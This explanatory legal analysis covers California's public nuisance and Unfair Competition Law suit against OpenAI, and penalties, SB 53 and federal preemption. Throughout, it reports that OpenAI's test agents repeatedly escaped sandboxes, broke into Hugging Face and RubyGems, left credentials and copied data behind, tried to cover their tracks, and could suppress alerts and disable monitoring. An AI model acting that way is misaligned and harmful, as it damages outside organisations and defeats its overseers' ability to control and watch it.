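This is probably the hardest question in the nuisance claim. The July attack is over, OpenAI has changed its test environment, and the disasters Bonta warns about have not happened.

California courts are reluctant to treat a possible harm as a nuisance. In *Beck Development v. Southern Pacific* (1996), a developer wanted to build houses on land where a railway company had once stored oil, and sued over the oil left in the ground. The appeals court ruled against the developer because it had not shown that the oil was a real danger to the public and not just a possible one.

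OpenAI can make a similar argument about power grids and hospitals. Its agents are not known to have disrupted either, and Bonta's complaint describes products and services that "could be at risk" in the future.

But a real danger can be a public nuisance before it causes a disaster. Storing explosives in the middle of a city is a textbook example. In *County of San Diego v. Carlstrom* (1961), a California appeals court treated old buildings as a nuisance partly because they were a fire hazard. The order in the lead paint case also covered homes where no child had yet been poisoned.

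So Bonta has to show that OpenAI's tests are more like the explosives than the buried oil. The repeated incidents are good evidence of this, whereas the developer in *Beck* could not point to dozens of earlier times the oil had escaped.

He can also quote OpenAI, which wrote in August that its models had become able to break into several computer systems through their security flaws, "absent sufficient safeguards" (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). This comes close to admitting that the models are dangerous by default. OpenAI will emphasise the qualification about safeguards and point to those it has added since July.

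The argument would then be about whether those safeguards work, and newer evidence matters more to that than further details of the July attack. OpenAI's October report on agents suppressing alerts, which Bonta cites, also found that the agents could disable monitoring, according to Boone. If that was still possible after the August improvements, it is hard to say the danger has passed. But if OpenAI found the problem in a controlled exercise and fixed it, the report looks more like evidence that its checks work.

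If the judge decides that OpenAI has already removed the danger, Bonta will probably get little or nothing from the nuisance claim. He could still collect civil penalties under the UCL, because they punish past violations.

### Which laws did OpenAI break?

The UCL bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta has to prove only one of these.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks some other law, whether civil or criminal, and whether federal, state or local. California's Supreme Court said in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them separate grounds for a lawsuit. A company that dumps waste illegally can therefore face a UCL case in addition to whatever the environmental law provides.

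Bonta's title page cites the UCL and section 3494, the provision on abating public nuisances. It is unclear which other laws he accuses OpenAI of breaking, and neither Boone nor Smalley names one. The nuisance law is an obvious basis for the UCL claim, because proving that OpenAI created a public nuisance would also prove an unlawful business practice, for which Bonta could seek penalties.

California's computer crime law would be a riskier choice. By borrowing it, Bonta would bring back the problem of intent that he otherwise avoids.

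He could also use SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking that law with a different model, and Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta also says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Ignoring a voluntary policy generally isn't unlawful unless a statute makes the policy binding. But a company that tells the public it is following a policy when it isn't may be committing fraud under the UCL.

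### What makes a business practice unfair?

A practice can be unfair even if no other law prohibits it. California's courts have never agreed on what "unfair" means in cases brought to protect the public. Some judges weigh the harm against the benefits, as in a nuisance case. Others want the state to point to a policy written into a specific law. A third group uses the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh.

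The federal legal test suits Bonta quite well because RubyGems and Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running these tests and could not prepare for them. OpenAI could reply that every company with a website has to expect hackers and should protect itself. That is true, but it is an awkward argument for OpenAI to make because it caused the attacks, even if by accident.

If the judge wants a specific policy, Bonta can cite the computer crime law without proving that OpenAI broke it. Legislators clearly wanted to protect computers from intruders, but they limited the law to people who act knowingly, so it is debatable whether that policy covers accidental intrusions.

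OpenAI's requests to legislators may matter too. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company asked for California's AI safety law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI can argue that this request implies the law doesn't already require it, while Bonta can respond that the company evidently considers such precautions practical and important, and should have taken them voluntarily.

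The "unfair" part of the UCL gives a judge more discretion than the other two, so it is the least predictable. If OpenAI's competitors used similar precautions, a judge with no clear rule to apply might hesitate to call OpenAI's unfair.

### Did OpenAI mislead people about its safeguards?

Under the UCL, a statement is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. This is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud. Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that a particular customer believed the statement, or that anyone lost money because of it.

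In the introduction to the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta paraphrases several assurances from OpenAI without giving dates. The table compares these assurances with what he says OpenAI did and with what is publicly known.

| What Bonta says OpenAI claimed | What he says it did | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections in training and tests | OpenAI confirms that it turned off hacking filters to measure the models' full ability |
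| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw agents on the internet without permission in May, and the test continued |
| It monitored its models robustly | It did not set up the continuous monitoring in its own Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire | OpenAI says monitoring it added later would have given more than a day's warning |
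| Its sandboxes were strong enough to prevent an escape that caused real damage | It kept testing despite evidence that they were not | Agents got out again within about a day of the restart in July |

The claims about oversight and sandboxes look most useful to Bonta because a judge can check them against what happened. The safeguards claim is weaker because OpenAI could argue that a sandbox is itself a safeguard, and that the protections "appropriate" for a closed test differ from those a public product needs.

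A lot will depend on OpenAI's exact words. If it wrote that it tests models in sandboxes, that was true, even though the sandboxes failed. If it wrote that the sandboxes prevented models from reaching the outside world, that was false by May at the latest. A promise to "take safety seriously" would probably be too vague to be legally deceptive. A description of OpenAI's tests that was accurate in 2024 could also have become misleading by 2026 if the company left it on its website.

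OpenAI could also argue that it had been open about the risks. It has published research on models that cheat and deceive, and Bonta himself mentions its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. But warning people that a technology is dangerous doesn't correct a false claim about how well you control it. The warnings could even make that claim more important to a worried customer.

A court would also have to decide whether these statements count as business practices. OpenAI didn't necessarily put them in advertisements, and many ChatGPT users have probably never read a safety report. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. It argued that the constitution protected these statements because they were part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court narrowly ruled that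 the UCL could apply, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers.

The same reasoning could cover OpenAI's descriptions of its own tests, but it would not cover the company's opinions about AI policy or the future of the technology. OpenAI might add that customers care about the product they use, not how the company tests an experimental model it never meant to sell. However, the July agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell.

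Bonta is challenging more than what OpenAI said before July. Smalley reports that he also accuses it of deceiving the public about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. This could be harder to prove, because OpenAI published a long and unflattering report on the attack. Bonta would need to show that something it published was false, or that its omissions made the rest misleading. For example, it would be misleading for OpenAI to present a list of its known incidents as complete if it knew about dozens more, but simply not mentioning the others might not be.

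### What could a court order OpenAI to do?

An injunction would probably affect OpenAI more than any payment. Bonta wants the court to stop the practices he considers unlawful, and the UCL allows the judge to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent them. An injunction must address a continuing or likely future problem, so OpenAI will again argue that it has fixed its tests.

Judges are often sceptical when a company changes its practices only after it is caught, because it could change back when the case ends. The judge could fairly easily make OpenAI's August promises binding by requiring the isolated sandboxes and extra monitoring that OpenAI says it is already introducing, and having an outside expert check them. OpenAI could hardly say that this was impossible, although it might object that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date.

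If OpenAI intentionally violated a UCL injunction, it could owe up to $6,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A violation lasting 100 days could cost up to $600,000. The judge could also hold the company in contempt.

Abatement can be expensive. In the lead paint case, the trial judge ordered the three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, because there wasn't enough evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use after that. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

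It is less obvious what OpenAI would have to clean up. Agents left messages, accounts, credentials and copied data on other people's systems, and some of this may still be there. The judge could make OpenAI find it, tell the owners and pay for its removal. The judge might also be able to order a fund to help outside organisations check their systems, but would need evidence that the tests had created a continuing danger for those organisations. The fund would resemble Delangue's request for computing power to build cyber defences.

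Abatement can't cover what people have already spent. The appeals court in the lead paint case emphasised that the fund was for removing a hazard, not for compensating anyone for past harm.

### Would OpenAI have to give up its profits?

Reports of the lawsuit differ on what OpenAI could have to pay. Smalley writes that Bonta wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. Boone writes that Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices, which Stanciuc calls by its legal name, disgorgement.

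Suppose a company earns an extra $50 million by skipping safety work and releasing a product two months early. Suppose customers also paid it $5 million for a safety feature that didn't work. Restitution would return the $5 million to the customers, but it wouldn't cover the $50 million, because nobody is owed that money. With disgorgement, the company could lose the $50 million too.

Private plaintiffs can't get this second kind of payment. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that under the UCL they can recover only money or property in which they have an ownership interest. But since January 2024, another state law has let the attorney general ask for disgorgement in UCL cases. The money goes to a fund for victims of consumer fraud.

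Bonta would still have to work out which profits came from the practices he objects to. The experimental model earned OpenAI nothing directly, because the company never released it. He could try to show that weak safeguards helped OpenAI release GPT-5.6 Sol sooner, or that customers signed up because of the company's safety promises. Both are plausible, but either would be very hard to quantify. Estimating what OpenAI saved by not monitoring its tests properly would be simpler.

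### How much could the civil penalties be?

The UCL allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and Bonta wants it from each defendant. One penalty is small for OpenAI, so the total it could pay depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. The law doesn't define this, so judges decide case by case. They usually look for a number of violations that reflects how the company broke the law and how many people it affected.

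The following figures are calculated maximums for one defendant, not forecasts. The total would double if both defendants were liable for every violation.

| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Times OpenAI lost control of its agents | 80 | $200,000 |
| Outside organisations notified by 30 September | 100 | $250,000 |
| Days that a misleading statement stayed online, over a year | 365 | $912,500 |
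| Agents that took part in the July attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Actions in Hugging Face's log of the attack | 17,613 | about $44 million |
| Misled users, if each counted | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The 80 incidents Bonta emphasizes would bring very little in penalties. Counting every action in the log would bring more, but most of those actions failed, and a judge might well find it artificial to treat each command as a separate business practice. Only the claim about misleading statements could plausibly lead to a penalty in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

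The best guide is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). California sued the company for hiding the risks of its pelvic mesh, an implant that caused some women severe and lasting pain. The trial judge counted misleading communications, such as brochures and the instructions packed with each device. He found 153,351 violations of the UCL and another 121,844 of a separate false advertising law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalties came to about $344 million.

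The appeals court accepted this way of counting but reduced the total to about $302 million. It removed the violations based on conversations between sales representatives and doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said.

Bonta could have the same problem with OpenAI's web pages. He might get visit counts from the company's records, but the same person can visit a page many times, and some visitors are automated programs. The number of ChatGPT users is also not a count of the people who read what OpenAI wrote about its sandboxes. He would probably have to separate Californians from everyone else, too.

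A judge could avoid these difficulties by counting days. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an online retailer had exaggerated how much customers saved by comparing its prices with misleading ones. The trial judge based the penalty on the number of days this went on, and an appeals court upheld a total of about $6.8 million. Counting days would give OpenAI a much smaller penalty than counting its users, unless Bonta found many separate statements that had been misleading for years.

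The judge also doesn't have to impose the maximum. The UCL requires the judge to consider how serious the violations were, how many there were, how long they lasted, whether they were wilful and how much money the defendant has. OpenAI's size would push the penalty up, while its detailed reports and new safeguards might bring it down. If OpenAI refused to answer a subpoena, that could count against it. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines, so a $2.5 billion penalty would lead to an appeal.

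Other states have higher limits. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and his claims also include public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reports that he is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. At that rate, 80 violations would cost $800,000, still trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

Half of any penalty that Bonta wins would go to the state and half to San Francisco, where he filed the case.

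## What precedent could the case set for harm done by AI agents?

California's lawsuit has not set a precedent yet and may end without setting one. A settlement would bind OpenAI but no other developer, while a published opinion from an appeals court would bind every trial judge in California. Even that opinion might cover only companies that lose control of their own agents during tests.

### What is new about the case?

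Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that California's suit appears to be the first by a US state over the July attack. The legal nonprofit LASST had sued over the attack seven weeks earlier, and nine other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Florida was the first of the nine. On 1 June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed an 83-page complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The harms he alleges include suicides, mass shootings and cognitive decline among minors, according to PPC Land. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for minors, including age prediction and parental controls (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

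Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits on 14 October. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the eight complaints.

These nine suits are mainly about people who chose to use a chatbot. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman describes a wave of cases about harm that happens "after a user interacts with an LLM" (large language model). She says the cases raise the question of whether AI models are like libraries.

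That question hardly matters in California's case. Nobody at Hugging Face asked the agents for anything, so OpenAI can't blame a user for misusing the product or acting on bad advice. OpenAI's terms of service don't help it much either, because the agents were not providing a service to Hugging Face when they broke in.

OpenAI may also have trouble keeping its arguments consistent. In a group of California cases over ChatGPT, it calls the chatbot "a software-based service" rather than a product, according to the National Law Review. Against Bonta, it might want to use the actual-knowledge rule from the lead paint case, but it would then have to compare itself to a company selling a product.

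Florida could still produce the first ruling on whether AI can be a public nuisance, since Uthmeier filed more than five months before Bonta. He wants a court to find that OpenAI created a public nuisance by marketing and selling ChatGPT in the state, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But a Florida ruling wouldn't bind a judge in San Francisco, and it would concern a product on the market rather than an experiment that escaped.

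### Which outcomes would bind other courts?

| Outcome | Whom it binds | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a demurrer | The two sides in this case | Whether the alleged facts could amount to a public nuisance or a violation of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) |
| Trial judgment | The two sides, although others may be able to use its findings against OpenAI | What OpenAI knew, whether it ran its tests unreasonably and whether the danger continues |
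| Published appellate opinion | All California trial courts | What counts as a public right, how much risk is enough and what a developer must have known |
| Settlement | OpenAI and the state | What OpenAI must do or pay, but no question of law |

The first important ruling will probably come on a demurrer. If the judge rejects it, attorneys general elsewhere will know that the nuisance theory can survive an early challenge. But the ruling won't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse.

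Judges have already disagreed about similar questions. In March 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a claim that Meta had designed Facebook negligently, reasoning that the platform was more like a service than a product. Later that year a federal judge in California, who did not have to follow that ruling, looked at each function of social media platforms separately instead of treating the platforms as products in their entirety.

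A higher court could get involved before a trial. If the trial judge dismissed the whole case, Bonta could appeal. If the judge let it continue, OpenAI could ask an appeals court to step in, though appeals courts turn down most such requests.

A trial judgment doesn't bind judges in other cases, but it could still be used against OpenAI there. In *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California's Supreme Court ruled that a party that has litigated an issue and lost may be barred from litigating it again against a new opponent. So if a judge found that OpenAI had run its tests carelessly, Hugging Face might not have to prove this in its own suit. It would still have to prove its losses and show that its claim isn't barred by the rule against negligence claims for purely financial harm. If OpenAI won, the judgment wouldn't bind Hugging Face, which isn't a party to California's case.

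Hugging Face may not be able to wait that long. Its shortest deadlines for suing expire around July 2028, and a complicated case could easily take longer than that to reach judgment. The company would have to sue before those deadlines or persuade OpenAI to extend them.

An appeals court would have to publish its opinion to create a binding precedent. California's appeals courts leave most of their opinions unpublished, and lawyers generally can't cite those. A published opinion binds every trial court in the state unless another appeals court disagrees or the state's Supreme Court overrules it. Courts in other states don't have to follow it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, took a much narrower view of public nuisance in its opioid case than California's courts had taken in their lead paint case.

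Setting a precedent could also take a very long time. Santa Clara County started the lead paint case in 2000, and the main appellate opinion came in 2017. Bonta's case should be faster because it has one main defendant and much more recent evidence, but AI systems may be very different by the time an appeals court rules.

A settlement is therefore realistic. OpenAI could promise specific safeguards and outside checks without admitting that it broke the law, and other states could then ask its competitors for the same terms. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that Meta's settlement with the states in August may have made attorneys general more eager to take on large technology companies.

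If OpenAI is worried about precedent, it has a reason to settle before an appeals court rules. Nike settled *Kasky*, the case about its statements on factory conditions, in 2003, after losing in California's Supreme Court. That ruling remained a precedent, and Bonta can cite it against OpenAI.

### How far would a ruling reach?

The July attack is an unusually simple case of harm by AI agents because OpenAI controlled everything from the models' training to the test environment. A win for Bonta would set an important but fairly narrow precedent that a developer can be responsible for failing to contain its own tests.

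Responsibility is much harder to assign when a customer is using the agent. Suppose a travel agency tells an agent to find cheap hotel rooms, and the agent breaks into a booking website to get the prices. The AI developer trained the model, another company may have built the software around it, and the travel agency chose the task and the settings. A ruling about OpenAI's test environment would give courts little guidance on how to divide the blame among them.

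Bonta's case also might not settle whether an agent's apparent intent counts as the company's, because it doesn't raise that question. LASST's suit, which relies on the computer crime law, is more likely to settle it.

The precedent also depends on which claim succeeds. If Bonta wins only because OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, other developers will learn to describe theirs more accurately, but one that had made no promises about safeguards could keep testing as before.

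A win on public nuisance would apply to how a company tests its models, regardless of what it tells the public. The law would change most if an appeals court ruled that repeated escapes can be a nuisance before they cause serious harm. States could then act after a near miss instead of waiting for agents to do something like shut down a hospital.

A loss for California could also set a precedent. If an appeals court ruled that the security of private servers is not a public right, the state would find it very hard to use nuisance law against hacking by agents, and legislators would have to pass new laws to cover it. A loss on narrower grounds, for example because OpenAI had already fixed its tests, would leave the legal question open.

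### What does California's AI safety law require?

California has a law written for advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally and from models that get around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model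 evading its developer's control.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't see these reports.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week OpenAI disclosed its role, the law did not require a report on the July attack. KQED's reasons are that reportable incidents must kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

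That conclusion is probably right, but it makes the law sound clearer than it is. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion is part of this category and covers only evaluations designed to bring out that kind of deception.

OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive their supervisors. According to Bot Mutiny, the BBC reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks. California could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, though it would still have to show that the deception revealed a higher risk of catastrophe.

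A missed report would matter little for the July attack itself. OpenAI announced its part within a day of making the connection, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The reporting rule could matter more for the dozens of incidents that OpenAI has not made public.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, 400 times the UCL maximum. A company can owe these penalties for failing to follow its own framework, which is close to Bonta's allegation that OpenAI failed to set up continuous monitoring. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its official framework under SB 53, he could use the same facts for both laws.

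The title page of his complaint doesn't cite SB 53, though. He may have wanted to avoid an argument about whether a hacking test with limited known damage posed a catastrophic risk. Public nuisance, unlike catastrophic risk under SB 53, has no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI might use SB 53 as a defence, arguing that legislators considered safety evaluations and deliberately treated them differently. In *Cel-Tech*, California's Supreme Court also said that nobody can use the UCL to attack conduct that legislators have specifically permitted. OpenAI's argument would be weak, because excusing a company from reporting conduct does not permit that conduct. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws.

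SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have fitted the July attack better. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest models could create "a false sense of security". Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but that the work isn't finished.

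### Should courts or legislators set the rules?

One advantage of general laws, such as public nuisance and the UCL, is that they don't depend on anyone having predicted the details of an incident. Legislators specifically considered models that escape their developers' control when they wrote SB 53, yet a major escape seven months after the law took effect fell mostly or entirely outside its reporting rules.

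Developers had warning of these laws in January 2025, when Bonta told businesses that California was not a "wild west" for AI and already had laws that applied to it, according to Clough (2025), in *California's AG Warns Businesses State Is Not AI 'Wild West'*.

Legal scholars were arguing about public nuisance long before the July attack. In *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), Leslie Kendrick, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued that historical objections to modern public nuisance suits were weak, and that the suits can be useful when other institutions have failed to deal with a harm.

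Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School answered her in *The New Public Nuisance* (2023). He argued that such cases leave judges to make policy that belongs to legislatures, with very little law to guide them. A company may then learn the standard only after a judge finds that it fell short.

Merrill's objection has some force here. An engineer can't tell from the phrase "substantial and unreasonable interference" whether a hacking test may use a shared package service. A statute could require complete isolation from the internet, or a person watching every test, but SB 53 doesn't, because it lets each developer write its own framework. Engineers also wouldn't need a detailed rule to avoid some of OpenAI's alleged failures. Most would know to stop a test when agents are on the internet without permission.

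In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work better than regulation when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the threat of paying for harm gives the company a reason to use what it knows. He argued that regulation works better when the company might escape a suit or couldn't pay for the damage.

Shavell concluded that society often needs both lawsuits and regulation, and that seems right for AI developers. OpenAI knows far more about its models than any official in Sacramento, which favours lawsuits. But lawsuits alone may not be enough, because RubyGems might never have found out who attacked it without outside researchers, and no developer could pay for a long failure of the national power grid.

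In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed making developers pay extra damages when a small accident reveals that they took a much larger, uninsurable risk. Developers would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe in advance, even though nobody could collect damages afterwards.

The July attack looks like the kind of warning Weil had in mind, because the agents had considerable access but did only modest known damage. A judge could weigh the risk of greater harm when setting UCL penalties, but if the attack counts as a single violation, the penalty could be at most $2,500.

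Lawsuits also affect developers unevenly. An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic, Meta or Google, although the BBC noted that all three have said their models carried out similar attacks. OpenAI would have to pay for stricter testing while its competitors could keep using cheaper methods, at least until someone sued them. A statute would apply the same rule to every large developer on the same date.

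But statutes can also be challenged in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it an unconstitutional attack on trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In November 2026, Meta sued Bonta over a ban on personalised feeds for children under 16. Courts have enforced public nuisance law for centuries, so OpenAI is more likely to dispute how it applies than to challenge the law itself.

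Some AI safety campaigners have welcomed the lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of Encode AI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, told the BBC that it "recognises something we at Encode have long raised alarms about". He had told KQED that the July attack was the first very big example of a capable model escaping in a way that harmed an outsider.

### Can the federal government stop the case?

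No federal measure now in force clearly blocks California's lawsuit. Under the rule of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a general law on how companies must test AI models. The federal hacking law doesn't stop states from enforcing their own rules.

Creating a federal AI regulator might not automatically end a case like Bonta's. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued power companies over greenhouse gas emissions under federal nuisance law. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating those emissions. The court didn't decide whether the states could have sued under their own nuisance laws.

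In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considers burdensome. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Preempting one takes an act of Congress or a regulation from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue it.

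The order also fits this lawsuit poorly because the UCL and public nuisance law aren't specific to AI and apply equally to paint manufacturers and online retailers. SB 53 would be a more obvious target for the task force. The Justice Department could still file a brief supporting OpenAI in the San Francisco court, but the judge would be free to reject it.

Congress has considered blocking state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That November, Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states must be able to apply existing laws to AI as well as write new ones. Congress left the provision out of the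 defence bill.

Pending bills have no legal force, but a future law could end the case if Congress wrote it broadly enough. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their guns, and it ordered courts to dismiss cases already under way. Cities had brought some of those cases as public nuisance suits. So the wording of any federal AI bill matters to OpenAI, especially whether it preempts general state laws or only laws written for AI.

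The audit commitments that OpenAI and other developers accepted in September 2026 are voluntary, so they don't displace California law or give OpenAI immunity. OpenAI might still cite them as evidence that the danger is falling and that the judge doesn't need to order anything more. If it later broke a commitment it had advertised, Bonta could call that deceptive.

OpenAI could also argue that California is trying to regulate AI development for the whole country, which the Constitution's protection of interstate trade might forbid. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so California has a much closer connection to its tests than it had to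 those farms.

Moving the case to a federal court would also be difficult. Companies often do this when the other side comes from a different state, but a state government doesn't count as a citizen for that purpose. OpenAI would need another reason, such as a claim that depends on federal law. The choice of court matters for precedent because a federal court's reading of California law doesn't bind the state's own judges.

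### Have other states followed California?

As of early December, no other state appears to have sued over the July attack. Alabama is probably the closest to suing, since it opened an investigation in August. OpenAI said then that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

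The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August may also have been preparing to sue. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* notes that a demand to preserve evidence is a standard first step before litigation. But Iowa, which led that group, sued in October with the coalition mainly concerned with ChatGPT and its users.

Other attorneys general have good reasons to wait. A demurrer ruling in San Francisco would show them early how a judge treats the nuisance claim, and any evidence that became public would save them work. They would also have to adapt the case to their own laws and show how OpenAI's tests affected people in their states, which is probably easier for California than for any other state.
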